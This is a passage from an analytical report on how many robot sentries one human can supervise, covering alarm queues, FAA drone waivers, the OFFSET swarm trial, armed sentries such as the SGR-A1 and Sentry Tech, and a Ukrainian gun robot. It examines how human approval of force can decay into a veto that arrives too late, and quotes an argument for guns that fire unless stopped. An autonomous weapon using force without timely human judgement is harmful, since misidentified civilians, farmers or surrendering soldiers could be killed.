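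Bad weather can also produce a long queue. An operator with five robots might normally be busy half the time, with alarms waiting two minutes for her attention. If a squall makes each robot raise 15 alarms an hour instead of three, she will receive about 37 alarms in half an hour and have time to judge 15. Even if the wind then drops completely, she will need about an hour and a half to clear the other 22, because ordinary alarms continue to arrive. An intruder who sets off an alarm just after the squall might not be seen for 45 minutes.

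A storm can fill the operator's queue with alarms, and so can an intruder who shakes the fence at one end of the site before an accomplice crosses at the other.

Owners can reduce this risk by having software group alarms from one place into a single item, so the operator judges a rattling fence once instead of 20 times. They can also keep a second operator on call. They can test whatever arrangement they choose with a simple drill in which staff set off every sensor within a minute and someone times how long the last alarm waits. The longest acceptable wait depends on how soon an intruder could do harm and, at armed sites, on how quickly someone must decide whether to use force.

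### One commander and a hundred robots

By these calculations, one operator can supervise between five and 11 robots. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) reported a field study in which one person supervised about a hundred. The study was part of OFFSET (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics), a programme run by the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). The team, led by the company Raytheon BBN, sent ground robots and small drones into mock towns at US Army training sites.

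In *How many robots can a single human supervise?*, an Oregon State University interview, Julie Adams says the aim was a system of up to 250 robots that could work across ten city blocks for about three hours. The final exercise had more than 100 robots active at once, most of them drones. A later article from the university, *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds*, says the team deployed up to 250 simultaneously. The workload measurements come from the final exercise, so they support a figure of about 100.

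The operator, whom the team called the swarm commander, worked in a virtual reality display and started a prepared mission plan by pressing a button. For other tasks, the commander chose a "play", a ready-made manoeuvre for a group of robots, adjusted it to the situation and sent it to the whole group. Adams compares this to a quarterback choosing a play in American football. The commander also had to watch for robots that had lost contact among the buildings, but never drove individual vehicles.

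The robots handled much of the routine work themselves. A drone with a low battery requested a replacement, and if its task required a constant presence, it stayed until the other drone arrived. A small drone's battery lasts about 20 minutes, so 100 drones would need about five battery changes a minute. Even at 15 seconds each, arranging these would have taken more time than the commander had. Adams says one person can supervise more robots if the robots recover from unexpected events without needing attention even every ten minutes. In fan-out terms, the team had lengthened the neglect time and let one interaction serve many robots.

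Adams and her colleagues measured the commander's workload with body-worn sensors and an algorithm that combined five components of workload into an overall estimate. The commander also rated workload, stress and fatigue every ten minutes. The overall estimate frequently crossed the threshold for overload, but the commander still completed the missions. According to the Oregon State University interview, each period of overload lasted three to five minutes and typically came in very stressful situations, such as when the drones were having trouble on a day with 29 mph winds. Workload rose while the commander prepared a play and fell sharply once the commander sent it. Starting the mission plan hardly changed workload. The commanders said afterwards that they had never felt unable to continue.

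*OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation* (2024) applied Oregon State's workload algorithm to people flying simulated delivery drones. The algorithm's estimates ran from 0 to 100, with 20 to 59 counted as normal and 60 or more as overload. OFFSET may have used a different threshold.

The "one person" in these reports is only the commander. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), an account by an OFFSET team, lists four other roles: a swarm operator, a swarm health engineer, a field operations officer and field support personnel. In that team the commander did not command the swarm directly. The field staff launched, recovered and maintained the robots, and the paper attributes the operations officer's role partly to short battery life and the safety rules of large tests. A guard company may need fewer people in the field, but it still needs someone to free a stuck robot or clean its lens.

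A swarm on a single mission is also much easier to supervise than the same number of robots at scattered guard posts. The commander knows the mission, and one order can occupy 20 robots. If one fails, another can replace it. An operator with 100 guard posts may get an alarm from a warehouse and then one from a reservoir. She has to judge each separately, and a robot at the warehouse can't replace a broken one at the reservoir. Hoque and colleagues similarly distinguish swarms, whose robots must coordinate to reach a common goal, from fleets, whose robots run the same software but work independently in separate places, and most guard companies have fleets.

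Overload also matters more in guarding. When a swarm commander was overloaded for four minutes, the robots could carry on with their orders, but an intruder at a guarded site may need only four minutes to get from the fence to the building. Completing a mission is also an easier standard to meet than noticing every intruder, because a commander can overlook several things and still succeed. Finally, the commanders were kept busy for about three hours, so the exercise provides little evidence of how an operator would perform in the ninth hour of an uneventful night shift.

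### Software that chooses which robot gets attention

An operator can answer the most urgent alarms first instead of taking them in order of arrival. Suppose the operator with nine robots gets graded alarms, one in ten of them red and the rest amber. If she finishes the alarm in hand and then always takes red ones first, a red alarm waits an average of two minutes instead of 18, and an amber alarm waits nearly 20. Her total work is the same, but the delay shifts to the alarms that probably matter least. Ranking helps little during a large attack, when most of the alarms may be red, and it delays the response to an intruder who sets off only an amber one.

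Ranking requires a rule for which robot or alarm comes first. In *Scaled Autonomy*, Swamy, Reddy and colleagues (2019) had software learn this rule from the choices an operator makes when she looks after only a few robots and can compare them all and choose sensibly which to help. The software then makes similar choices when there are too many robots for her to follow.

The method gives each robot a score, *φ* (phi), for how useful it would be for the operator to take control of it. It assumes that she chooses robot *i* out of *n* robots with this probability:

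*P*(*i*) = *e*^*φ*(*i*) / (*e*^*φ*(1) + … + *e*^*φ*(*n*))

For three robots with scores of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 67, 24 and 9 per cent. The software searches for the scoring method that makes the operator's actual choices most probable.

The formula compares robots with each other, so it can learn correctly from the ones the operator did not choose. If two robots were in trouble and she helped the worse one, a simpler program that sorts robots into "helped" and "not helped" would wrongly learn that the other was fine. In a test with simulated operators, the comparative method picked the same robot as the true scores 79 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent for the simpler program. A control room that trains software on its alarm records faces the same problem, because an alarm that nobody answered during a busy spell may have been important.

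Twelve people then tried the method in a video game where robots had to reach a goal, avoid hazards and collect health packs. Each person first managed four robots so that the software could learn from that session, and then managed 12 with and without its help. To help, the software regularly switched the player to the robot with the highest score. The teams scored significantly better with this help, and players' average rating of how easy the task was rose from 2.9 to 4.5 on a seven-point scale. Players also felt more successful, but that difference was no longer statistically reliable after they had seen their scores.

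In an earlier trial, the software only highlighted the suggested robot and let the player choose. Players found this confusing and preferred automatic switching. The researchers also demonstrated the method with three small real robots, but the only driver was a member of the team, so the demonstration shows little more than that the method can run on real hardware.

The method has two weaknesses for guard work. First, it copies the operator's priorities, and Swamy and colleagues acknowledge that if these are poor, it can do no better than the operator. Operators who routinely ignore one troublesome camera would teach the software to rank that camera last. Second, it scores each robot independently. Two weak alarms from neighbouring cameras, half a minute apart, may together be good evidence that someone is walking between them, but separate scores would miss this.

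In later work, several supervisors share the robots. Hoque and colleagues describe methods in which software ranks the robots by urgency and assigns each supervisor who is free to the most urgent one. After an initial training period, their preferred version gives priority to robots that have failed completely, then to robots whose choice of action is uncertain, then to robots at risk of failing. A supervisor stays with a robot for a minimum time, which prevents constant switching. A robot that the software rates as not needing help gets none, even if a supervisor is free.

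In a test with 100 simulated robots and ten supervisors, the fleet achieved up to 8.8 times as much for each unit of supervisors' time with this method as with the alternatives. However, the supervisors were computer programs that always knew the situation and switched between robots instantly. When two people supervised four real robot arms pushing blocks, the advantage was small. One likely reason is that there are often several equally good ways to push a block. The robots learned from people's varied examples and appeared unsure even when they didn't need help.

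A robot sentry that alerted an operator when its classification was uncertain would be useful, but it would send no alert if it classified a crawling man as a deer with high confidence.

### Sharing robots among operators

Operators can handle more robots if they share them. If two operators supervise seven robots each, with the alarm rates used above, an alarm waits 4.7 minutes on average. If they share all 14 and whoever is free takes the next alarm, the average falls to 1.9 minutes. The supervision ratio is still seven, but neither operator sits idle while alarms wait for the other. However, each operator has to know twice as many places.

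*Adaptive Workload Allocation for Multi-human Multi-robot Teams for Independent and Homogeneous Tasks* (Mina, Kannan and colleagues, 2020) proposes software that divides work among patrol robots partly according to how well their operators are coping. The software rates the condition and performance of every robot, and the condition of anyone operating one, from 0 to 1, and divides the patrol area accordingly. Suppose two robots with perfect ratings share a site, one driving itself and the other under an operator whose stress readings put her at 0.5. The formula gives her robot about 29 per cent of the area instead of half. If she stops working altogether, her robot's share falls to zero. The boundary between the robots' areas moves gradually because a sudden change could overwhelm an operator.

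*Cognitive Load-based Affective Workload Allocation for Multi-human Multi-robot Teams* (Jo, Wang et al., 2023) tested a related idea on a task close to guard work. Sixteen pairs of people watched camera feeds from six small robots driving along a corridor past a row of rooms. They had to click on a feed when it showed an abnormal object. A correct click added one point and a wrong one subtracted three. Each person had at most five feeds, a limit taken from an earlier experiment.

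In the simplest version, each person kept the same number of feeds throughout. In other versions, software moved feeds from one person to the other based on their workloads, which it estimated from wearable sensors and a webcam, from the participants' own ratings, or from both.

| How the feeds were divided | Average team score |
|---|---|
| Fixed | 372 |
| By participants' own ratings | 376 |
| By sensors | 404 |
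| By ratings and sensors | 402 |

The sensor-based version scored about 8 per cent higher than the fixed one. But differences as large as those in the table would arise by chance about one time in ten, above the usual limit of one in 20. Jo and colleagues accepted the looser limit because they considered the study exploratory.

An owner may have more use for the version in which the pairs discussed beforehand how to divide the feeds and then kept to that division. Relative to each team's own average, they scored 1.03, nearly matching the 1.04 for the most elaborate version, in which the software used ratings and sensors and asked for consent before each change. The differences among these versions were no more statistically certain, but a short conversation at the start of a shift costs nothing and doesn't require anyone to wear a brain-activity sensor.

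Participants watched for only five minutes at a time, with breaks, so the experiment can't show whether sharing feeds keeps people alert over a long shift. The abnormal objects also appeared much more often than intruders do.

### The supervision ratio as a limit in planning

Planners can also set a maximum ratio and work out what it costs. Khatim and Arief (2026), in *Optimized Human-Robot Co-Dispatch Planning for Petro-Site Surveillance under Varying Criticalities*, did this for an imaginary security system based on the layout of a large Saudi petroleum complex. Their model chooses where to build command centres and how many people and robots to put in each, at the lowest total cost. Every site must be close enough to its command centre for help to arrive in time, and each centre must have enough people for its robots:

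*people* ≥ *α* × *robots*

Here *α* (alpha) is the required number of people per robot, so if *α* is one third, each person may supervise up to three robots. The smaller of the two test cases had 50 sites and 15 possible locations for command centres. The researchers compared limits of three robots per person in a cautious scenario, five in a middle one, and ten in a future one.

| Scenario | Most robots allowed per person | Robots | People | Actual robots per person | Cost |
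|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 3 | 207 | 149 | 1.4 | $692,450 |
| Middle | 5 | 229 | 127 | 1.8 | $610,175 |
| Future | 10 | 256 | 98 | 2.6 | $508,000 |

Khatim and Arief conclude that raising the limit from three robots per supervisor to ten cuts costs by up to 27 per cent. Their results make this doubtful, because none of the plans comes near its limit. In the cautious scenario, 207 robots would need 69 supervisors at three robots each, but the plan has 149 people.

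The extra people come from another rule in the model, which divides the work at each site between people and robots. If a refinery needs 15 units of security work and the rule gives people one and a half times as much of it as robots, the refinery gets six robots and nine people whatever the supervision limit is. The researchers changed this division from one scenario to the next, and made robots 10 per cent cheaper in the middle scenario and 20 per cent cheaper in the future one. Those changes probably account for most or all of the saving. To find out how the supervision limit affects cost, they would have to change only that limit.

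The model's prices and workloads are synthetic, and the paper acknowledges that a fixed ratio leaves out operators' mental workload, their trust in the robots and partial breakdowns. The model also doesn't include a queue of alarms, so a plan could meet every response-time limit in the model while alarms wait for someone to look at them. A company could still use the model by first using the queueing calculation to find the highest ratio at which alarms wait no longer than it can accept, and then entering that ratio as the limit.

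### Ratios in use and under aviation permits

Owners rarely publish how many robots each operator supervises. Aviation permits are more informative because in the United States one pilot may fly several drones at once only with specific permission from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

Percepto makes drones that are kept in docking stations and inspect or monitor industrial sites. Until November 2023, each drone needed its own pilot. The FAA then allowed one person to operate up to 30, as McNabb (2023) reported in *Percepto Receives Waiver to Operate 30 Drones Autonomously*. The FAA's *Certificate of Waiver* (2025) keeps that limit from 12 May 2025 to 31 December 2028. The FAA can cancel the waiver at any time, and this one replaced another issued in 2025, so a customer should ask Percepto for the current certificate.

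The waiver comes with 27 conditions. Many of them reduce how often a drone needs its pilot:

- The drones stay below 200 feet and inside a mapped boundary, and automatically follow routes that someone has planned in advance. The pilot may fly manually when necessary.
- Each drone has an independent system for ending the flight safely inside the boundary if its control system fails. The pilot must check this system and the boundary control before every flight.
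- A failure in one drone must not affect any of the others.
- The control station warns the pilot if a drone loses its link, crosses the boundary or performs poorly, and starts emergency actions automatically.
- The company surveys each site beforehand, monitors the launch and landing areas to keep bystanders out, and supplies whatever flight crew it described in its application.

The last condition means that a ratio of 30 drones to one pilot is not necessarily 30 drones to one employee.

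Sunflower Labs, whose Beehive drones guard commercial and residential property, has announced an FAA waiver that lets one pilot fly up to six drones at once, according to Design & Development Today's *Startup Granted FAA Waiver Allowing One Pilot to Fly Up to Six Drones at Once*. Each drone can fly for up to eight hours a day. If each flew its full eight hours and the company spread the flights evenly over the day, two of the six would be in the air at any time, although all six might take off together after an alarm.

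The table lists these permits alongside other figures from guarding and research. The figures measure different things, so a higher number doesn't mean a better system.

| Setting | Number per person | What the number means |
|---|---|---|
| Nahal Oz, 2016 | 15 camera views | What soldiers actually watched |
| Experiment by Jo and colleagues | Up to 5 camera feeds | Maximum in five-minute tasks |
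| Sunflower Labs | Up to 6 drones | Permission to fly, as announced by the company |
| Percepto | Up to 30 drones | Permission to fly, under 27 conditions |
| SMP Robotics | Up to 50 robots at one facility | What the software supports, with no stated number of operators |
| OFFSET | About 100 robots | Field exercise with one shared mission |

The FAA's waivers concern the safety of other aircraft and of people and property on the ground. Before granting one, the agency has to be satisfied that a pilot can keep 30 drones from crashing or straying, but it doesn't have to consider whether the same person can recognise an intruder in 30 video streams. A security company that cites its waiver as proof that one employee can guard 30 sites is therefore claiming more than the FAA has approved.

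The queueing calculation shows that flying 30 drones and answering their alarms can be very different workloads. If each drone raised one alarm an hour and the pilot spent two minutes on each alarm, the alarms would take up the entire hour. To keep the pilot busy no more than 70 per cent of the time, each drone could raise only about one alarm every 86 minutes, not counting any time the pilot spent flying.

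## What the robot does after an alarm, from a warning to gunfire

An operator who accepts an alarm as real still has to choose a response. The intruder may turn out to be a lost hiker, so it makes sense to start with responses that do little harm, such as making a recording that she can later delete, and to leave irreversible ones, such as shooting, until last.

The table lists the responses roughly in order, from a warning to gunfire. Most of the times listed are guesses for an ordinary site, but the one for gunfire comes from Israeli sources, who have said that permission to fire the guns on the Gaza fence can come in under two minutes. The last column shows how far an intruder would walk in that time at 1.4 metres a second.

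| Response | Harm if the alarm was wrong | Who usually decides | Time it takes | Distance walked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record | Some loss of privacy | Machine | None | None |
| Send a robot or drone closer | A wasted trip or a collision | Machine or operator | 1 minute | 84 m |
| Light or voice warning | A fright | Machine or operator | 20 seconds | 28 m |
| Call a guard | A wasted trip or a confrontation | Operator | 3 minutes | 252 m |
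| Non-lethal force | Injury, occasionally death | Operator | 10 seconds | 14 m |
| Gunfire | Death | Operator, often with an officer's permission | Up to 2 minutes | Up to 168 m |

A guard who needs three minutes to arrive must get the call while the intruder is still about 250 metres from his goal. If the sensors detect people at only 100 metres, the guard will always arrive too late, and the operator can use only warnings and force. Detecting intruders further away therefore protects them as well as the site, because it leaves time for gentler responses.

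A warning can be loud enough to act as force. *SGR series*, Samsung Techwin's sales brochure for the SGR-A1, which it calls the SGR-1, describes a loudspeaker that can carry an operator's warnings or "suppress" people with a very loud alarm. IFSEC Global's *Samsung Techwin's latest* describes a tone powerful enough to make intruders feel sick and drop to the ground. An owner who lets the machine give warnings by itself should limit their volume.

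Armies also fire warning shots. South Korean soldiers fired them when North Korean troops crossed the line inside the Demilitarized Zone (DMZ), and the troops went back and no one was hurt, according to DW. A North Korean general accused the South of firing more than ten machine-gun rounds to raise tensions. A remote gun could fire the same shots, but someone would still have to judge how the other army might react.

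### Non-lethal guns in the West Bank

In 2022 Israel installed remote-controlled turrets above the Al Arub refugee camp and in the city of Hebron. The turrets fire tear gas, stun grenades and sponge-tipped bullets, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Israel deploys remote-controlled robotic guns in West Bank* (2022). A soldier inside a guard tower selects a target and presses a button. The software keeps the gun on the target and fires only after accounting for distance, wind and speed.

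The Hebron turret tracks targets automatically, but a soldier chooses whom to shoot at. The OECD's *Israel Deploys AI-Controlled Machine Gun at Hebron Checkpoint* (2022), a machine-written entry in a database of AI incidents, overstates the turret's autonomy by describing it as one that "autonomously tracks and fires at targets". The chief executive of the manufacturer, Smart Shooter, says that a person always decides whom to shoot at. She has an obvious interest in saying so, but the residents' accounts don't contradict her. A 19-year-old student said that the gun was faster than the soldiers, but a soldier aiming with a computer's help would also be faster.

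The army says that the turrets keep soldiers out of danger, improve accuracy and let soldiers aim at "less sensitive" parts of the body. Residents of Al Arub say that the guns fire without warning and have repeatedly drenched the camp in gas. A spokeswoman for the Israeli rights group B'Tselem pointed out that sponge bullets can kill. Both sides may be right, because the turrets could reduce the harm from each shot but still increase the total harm if soldiers fire more often. Finding out would require counts of shots and injuries from before and after the installation.

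### Injuries and failures by unarmed robots

Even a robot with no weapon can hurt someone. In July 2016 one of Knightscope's 300-pound K5 patrol robots knocked down a 16-month-old boy at a shopping centre in Palo Alto, California. His parents said that it ran over his foot and kept going. He had scrapes and swelling but no broken bones. Knightscope apologised but said that the robot had swerved to avoid the boy, that he had run backwards into it, and that it had then stopped. The company also said that the robot had recorded no vibration and no motor fault of the kind an obstacle causes.

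Whichever account is right, that last detail means a K5 could knock over a small child without registering the contact, so no alarm would have told an operator to check on him.

In 2019 a woman in Huntington Park, California, saw a fight break out near a K5 that the city had put on patrol in a park. She pressed its emergency button repeatedly, but the robot played a message asking her to step out of the way and drove on. Someone else had to phone the police. The police chief later explained that the button was not yet connected to his department and that calls went to Knightscope.

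The K5 could film the park, follow its route and play recorded messages, but it couldn't recognise a fight or understand why someone was pressing its button. In this case the robot was arguably worse than none, because the woman spent time pressing a button that didn't reach the police. Before putting such a robot on patrol, an owner can press the button and time how long a person takes to answer.

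### A budget of 71 seconds

An intruder detected 100 metres from a building and walking towards it at 1.4 metres a second will reach it in about 71 seconds. The robot and its operator have to complete their response in that time. Suppose the software tracks him for 5 seconds before it raises an alarm, the operator needs an average of 30 seconds to judge the clip, and a spoken warning takes 20 seconds, including the time the intruder needs to obey. That leaves about 16 seconds for the alarm to wait in the queue.

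The operator must therefore finish judging an alarm within 46 seconds of it being raised. The table assumes that each robot raises 12 alarms an hour, slightly fewer than a South Korean outpost did in 2020. As in the earlier queueing example, alarms arrive at random times and the time needed to judge them varies at random.

| Robots per operator | Average wait | Not judged within 46 seconds | Not even opened within 46 seconds |
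|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 seconds | 25% | 3% |
| 3 | 13 seconds | 34% | 10% |
| 5 | 30 seconds | 46% | 23% |
| 7 | 70 seconds | 63% | 44% |
| 9 | 270 seconds | 86% | 77% |

Even with one robot, the operator is late a quarter of the time, mostly because some clips take much longer than 30 seconds to judge. With seven robots, the average wait alone takes nearly all of the 71 seconds. A man running at 5 metres a second would cover the distance in 20 seconds.

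Owners can gain time by detecting intruders farther away or putting obstacles in their path. Every extra 100 metres of detection range adds 71 seconds if the intruder is walking, and a second fence adds the time it takes to climb, which might be a minute.

Military chains of command can take far longer than these budgets allow. At 7:41 a.m. on 3 May 2020, North Korean soldiers fired four heavy machine-gun rounds at a South Korean guard post in the DMZ. Yang gives the response minute by minute:

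- At 7:51 the post's deputy commander found three bullet marks on the outer wall.
- At 7:56 a battalion commander, who was on his way to work, ordered the post to return fire.
- From 8:01 to 8:04 the crew tried to fire a K-6 heavy machine gun by remote control, but its firing pin had broken, and three attempts to get it working failed.
- At 8:13 a regimental commander, watching by video, ordered soldiers to use a K-3 light machine gun instead. They moved it into position and fired 15 rounds.

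It took the first 15 of those 32 minutes to find out what had happened and get an order. Another 17 passed before the first shot, largely because the remote gun was broken. The soldiers at the post could pick up another weapon, but an unstaffed post could not have returned fire until someone arrived.

Responding slowly also had an advantage, because a gun set to return fire automatically might have done so within seconds of an accidental shot. The United Nations Command (2020), which supervises the armistice, could not determine whether the North Koreans had fired deliberately or by mistake. It found that both sides had broken the armistice.

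### How approval turns into a veto that comes too late

If the operator with five robots had to approve every warning, 46 per cent of the intruders that the robots detect would get too close before she finished judging the alarm, according to the table. The owner could hire another operator, but it would be cheaper to change a setting so that each robot responds after 46 seconds unless she stops it.

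The robots now respond to 46 per cent of alarms before the supervisor has finished judging them, and to 23 per cent before she has opened them, although the same person is still at the screen and the owner can still say that a human supervises every response. Five robots raise 60 alarms an hour, so her veto would come too late about 28 times an hour. With nine robots, it would come too late for 86 per cent of alarms.

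Nearly all of those alarms would be false. Robots that respond with a recorded voice would only make noise and confuse deer, but robots that respond with gunfire would shoot at the deer and eventually at a farmer.

An operator under pressure can cause the same change without touching a setting. If she approves each alarm as soon as it opens, the machine is in effect making the decision, although the log will record a human approval every time.

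A site can let its robots switch on a light or play a warning by themselves but require them to wait for approval before using any force. If an intruder stops to listen for half a minute, the operator has that much longer to assess him.

Velez-Green (2015), in *The South Korean Sentry*, argued that a gun that can fire unless stopped would deter North Korea better than one that has to wait for approval. He reasoned that attackers who came in waves or at several places at once could overwhelm operators, and that a sniper could escape in the time it took to get permission. He conceded that if such a gun picked the wrong person, the operator would probably switch it off too late to save the first victims.

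His argument is much weaker for a lone person walking across open ground. By his figures, the SGR-A1 can detect people up to a mile away at night and shoot them from up to 800 metres. An intruder detected at a mile needs about ten minutes to come within range of the gun and another nine and a half to reach the robot. Even the overloaded operator with nine robots, whose alarms wait four and a half minutes on average, would usually have time to look. Velez-Green's argument is stronger in fog, in thick woods or during a mass attack, when there is less time. But in those conditions the software is also most likely to misidentify a target or the operator is least able to stop it.

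### The SGR-A1's challenge, and who fires

Most accounts of the SGR-A1 describe a similar sequence:

1. The robot detects a person and alerts a command centre.
2. A voice from the loudspeaker challenges the person, who can identify himself with a code word.
3. The software checks for signs of surrender, such as a dropped weapon and raised hands.
4. If the person neither gives the code nor surrenders, the robot can sound an alarm, fire rubber bullets or use its machine gun.

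The Register's *South Korea to field gun-cam robots on DMZ* (2007) found no sign that the robot could warn anyone before it fired. The Register probably had incomplete information, since other accounts and Samsung's brochure describe spoken warnings.

Accounts disagree about whether a person has to order the robot to fire. Gibson (2010), a freelance journalist, wrote that Samsung openly advertised in 2006 that the robot could fire without an operator, and that South Korea later made a "rhetorical U-turn". Lin, Abney and Bekey (2008), in a report for the US Navy on military robots, listed "autonomous firing of its weapon" among the robot's abilities.

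Velez-Green considered the reports of automatic fire reliable, but part of his evidence is weak. He cites Myung Ho Yoo, the leader of the Samsung team, who said in 2007 that "the ultimate decision about shooting should be made by a human, not the robot." Velez-Green infers from the word "should" that the robot is able to decide, but Yoo may have been describing how the system works. Velez-Green also cites the navy report by Lin and colleagues and several news outlets, so his account and those sources don't all count as separate confirmation.

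Samsung denied that the robot could fire on its own. In 2007 the company said that a person had to turn a key before pressing the fire button, and in 2010 its spokesman said that the robots "cannot automatically fire". Its brochure describes "remote operation" of the weapons, with the operator holding intruders down while a strike team is on its way. Human Rights Watch (2012), which campaigns against autonomous weapons, also wrote that the robot fires if a human gives the command. Army Technology said the same of the robots that South Korea tested in 2010.

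Soldiers probably had to approve fire whenever the army used the robot. No outsider seems to have published a test of the software, so whether it also had an automatic mode is unknown. An early version may have had one that Samsung later removed or locked. If so, both sets of reports could be accurate.

It is also unclear where the robot served. SIPRI's *Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems* (2017), a survey by a Stockholm peace research institute, lists the SGR-A1 as retired. It says South Korea never fielded the robot in the DMZ, because the armistice forbids weapons there, and that it tested the robot in Afghanistan and Iraq instead. That is a poor reason to rule out the DMZ, because the guard post hit there in 2020 had at least two kinds of machine gun, one fired remotely. Army Technology places the 2010 trial at a guard post on the southern side of the buffer zone.

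According to SIPRI, the SGR-A1 reportedly needed at least two people per robot, an operator and a commander. In eight-hour shifts, that comes to at least six people a day for each robot. Velez-Green, by contrast, describes operators in Seoul who each monitor several robots.

### Super aEgis II and Sentry Tech

DoDAAM originally designed the Super aEgis II to carry out every step by itself, from detection to firing. It could question and warn people through a speech interface. According to SIPRI, prospective buyers worried that it might make mistakes and asked for safeguards, so the company revised it to offer approval, veto and full autonomy as separate modes. In approval mode, which all its customers reportedly use, an operator must enter a password to unlock the gun and then give a manual command to fire. The company's word is the only evidence that customers use this mode, and a buyer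 could presumably switch modes without telling anyone.

The buyers are reportedly Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, which use the turret to guard air bases and other important sites. DoDAAM says the turret can detect a person three kilometres away by day and 2.2 kilometres away at night. A person walking across open desert would need about 36 minutes to cover that distance by day and 26 minutes at night, so these owners lose little by waiting for approval.

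No one has reliably reported that Sentry Tech on the Gaza fence can fire automatically. When an observer in the operations room sees an intruder, she opens the top of the tower and raises the gun, according to StrategyPage's *FemBots Roam The Desert* (2010). A 12.7-millimetre gun has a range of 2,000 metres, and a 7.62-millimetre gun 800 metres. The observer may fire only if an officer authorises it, as The National's *Israel paves the way for killing by remote control* explains.

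Raising the gun also works as a warning. StrategyPage and Israeli sources say that many people turn back when they see it come out. The guns have also killed people. The National reported that Israeli media put the number at several dozen and that the army refused to give a figure, so nobody outside the army can compare how many people turned back with how many were shot.

The Israeli army promised more at the start, when an official said that "we will be able to distinguish between terrorists and innocent civilians", as Greenberg reported in *IDF deploys new anti-terror system around Gaza*. Another official said that the system was not meant to replace soldiers on the ground. A good camera is not enough to tell farmers from fighters. When NPR correspondent Emily Harris visited the fence in 2016 for a story carried by Michigan Public, a soldier identified a man on a red tractor as a farmer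 and a man with a motorcycle in an olive grove as a member of Hamas. Having a motorcycle in an olive grove does not show that a man belongs to Hamas, so the soldier must have relied on other knowledge or guessed. An observer at a screen a couple of miles away has to make the same judgement, and the officer who authorises fire depends on her description.

### Why a sentry must recognise surrender

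According to Velez-Green, Samsung's engineers programmed the SGR-A1 to treat any human in the DMZ as an enemy. South Korean civilians live in the zone, in the farming village of Daeseong-dong, and South Korean soldiers work there, including the three whom a mine injured in September 2026. Velez-Green considers the programming reasonable, partly because he believes the zone is too heavily fortified for civilians to live there. His other reason is that most North Korean refugees leave through China, but some cross the border, including the men who defected in November 2020 and February 2021.

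Presuming that someone is an enemy also doesn't reveal what he intends to do next. An enemy soldier who has dropped his weapon no longer threatens anyone, and the laws of war protect him. Sparing him is also practical, because soldiers have less reason to surrender if they expect a gun to fire at them even after they raise their hands.

SIPRI notes that sentry robots recognise people mainly by heat and movement and can't tell civilians from soldiers. The SGR-A1 can reportedly recognise raised arms, and Human Rights Watch published a photograph of a test in which a man playing a surrendering soldier faces the robot. But a real defector may be crawling, wounded, swimming or carrying a child, and may not hear or understand the challenge. If software recognised 95 of every 100 people who tried to surrender, a gun that needed no human approval to fire could shoot the other five.

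Friendly soldiers pose a similar problem. A code word fails if a soldier is unconscious, has forgotten it or is too far away for the microphone. DoDAAM has worked on software that would tell friend from foe by uniform, but enemies can wear the same uniform. The North Korean commandos who set out to kill South Korea's president in 1968 wore South Korean uniforms.

A human guard may shoot early because he fears for his life, and an attacker can fake a surrender to get close to him. If a robot sentry's operator holds fire and the surrender is a trick, the army loses a machine that cost about $200,000 rather than a guard. That is a reason to allow more time for surrender, unless the robot's gun is the only protection for soldiers further back.

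### The Ukrainian robot that held a position for 45 days

In the summer of 2025, Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade used a ground robot instead of infantry at a front-line position for 45 days. The robot, a Droid TW 12.7 from the Ukrainian company DevDroid, carries a machine gun. A spokesperson for the 3rd Army Corps, which released a video of the operation, called it "Ukraine's first fully robotic defensive operation of a position", according to Washington Technology's *A Ukrainian ground robot defended a position from Russian assault*.

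A human operator about ten kilometres away controlled a Ukrainian robot gun used against Russian forces on the eastern front. Drones overhead detected Russian movement, and once someone had confirmed a threat, the operator received a signal and fired the gun. OECD's *Ukrainian AI Robot Gunner Repels Russian Forces on Eastern Front*, another machine-written database entry, wrongly says that "the AI system directly engaged enemy forces". Ukrainian officials told Washington Technology that a soldier must control everything that happens in war.

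The officials said that there is never enough battery charge or ammunition, and that crews fit larger batteries or give each robot two to four of them to make up for the limited charge. So during the robot's six weeks at the intersection, somebody had to recharge and reload it regularly, either by bringing it back or by going out to it. *Our terminator*, from the Ukrainian military's news outlet ArmyInform, says that the robot "went on combat duty" for 45 consecutive days, which would fit repeated trips. None of these accounts specifies how often the robot left its position or what covered the position while it was away.

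The robot might have needed one person to operate the gun, one to fly the drones and one to confirm targets. Staffing those three posts around the clock in eight-hour shifts would take roughly nine people, and two more to charge, load and repair the robot would make 11, not counting a commander. The real crew may have been smaller, especially if some posts weren't staffed all day. Infantry in a trench also need relief, supplies and drones, so the robot may not have greatly reduced the number of people needed, and its main benefit was that nobody had to sit in the trench.

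Ukrinform's *AFU showcase ground robot holding frontline position for 45 days* attributes the story to the corps' own Telegram channel, and ArmyInform repeats the same statement. The corps says that the Russians never broke through and that it lost no soldiers. The claim that a remotely operated gun helped hold an intersection is credible, but without the number of attacks or a Russian account, nobody can tell how hard the position was to hold.

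DevDroid has since added software that helps its robots' operators detect people at longer range, according to the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank. The software automates more of the detection, but the operator still does the firing.

In January 2026, three Russian soldiers surrendered to a Ukrainian ground robot near Lyman. The robot had a remote operator, who could see that they were giving up and hold fire. A robot with only a camera and a gun can't search prisoners or tie their hands, so an army that invites people to surrender to one also has to plan how the prisoners will reach its soldiers, possibly under fire from the prisoners' own side.

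Ground robots often fail to reach their position. One Ukrainian officer quoted by the Lowy Institute said that in some conditions, Russian drones and rough ground stop them four times out of five. At that rate, a crew would need five attempts on average to get one robot into position. Washington Technology puts the price of a ground robot at $10,000 to $30,000, so if every failure destroyed the robot, the crew would lose four robots, worth $40,000 to $120,000, for each one that arrived. A robot that arrives can still lose its link to the operator. Ukrainian crews use Starlink satellites but also keep radio backups and airborne relays, because a gun that needs human approval can't fire when its operator can't reach it.

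## How a whole line of robot sentries can fail at once

Along a guarded border, 20 cameras or guns may depend on the same cable, so a digger that cuts it disables them all, whereas a ground robot that loses its radio link deprives its crew of only one gun. Engineers use the term common-cause failure when one event or fault disables several supposedly separate sentries together.

Owners tend to prepare for single faults. If one camera breaks, the operator can turn the neighbouring cameras towards the gap or send a guard to stand there. If the whole line fails, no working cameras are left to turn, and there are usually far too few guards to cover every gap.

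### What the sentries share

| Shared part or condition | How it can fail | What the operator would notice |
|---|---|---|
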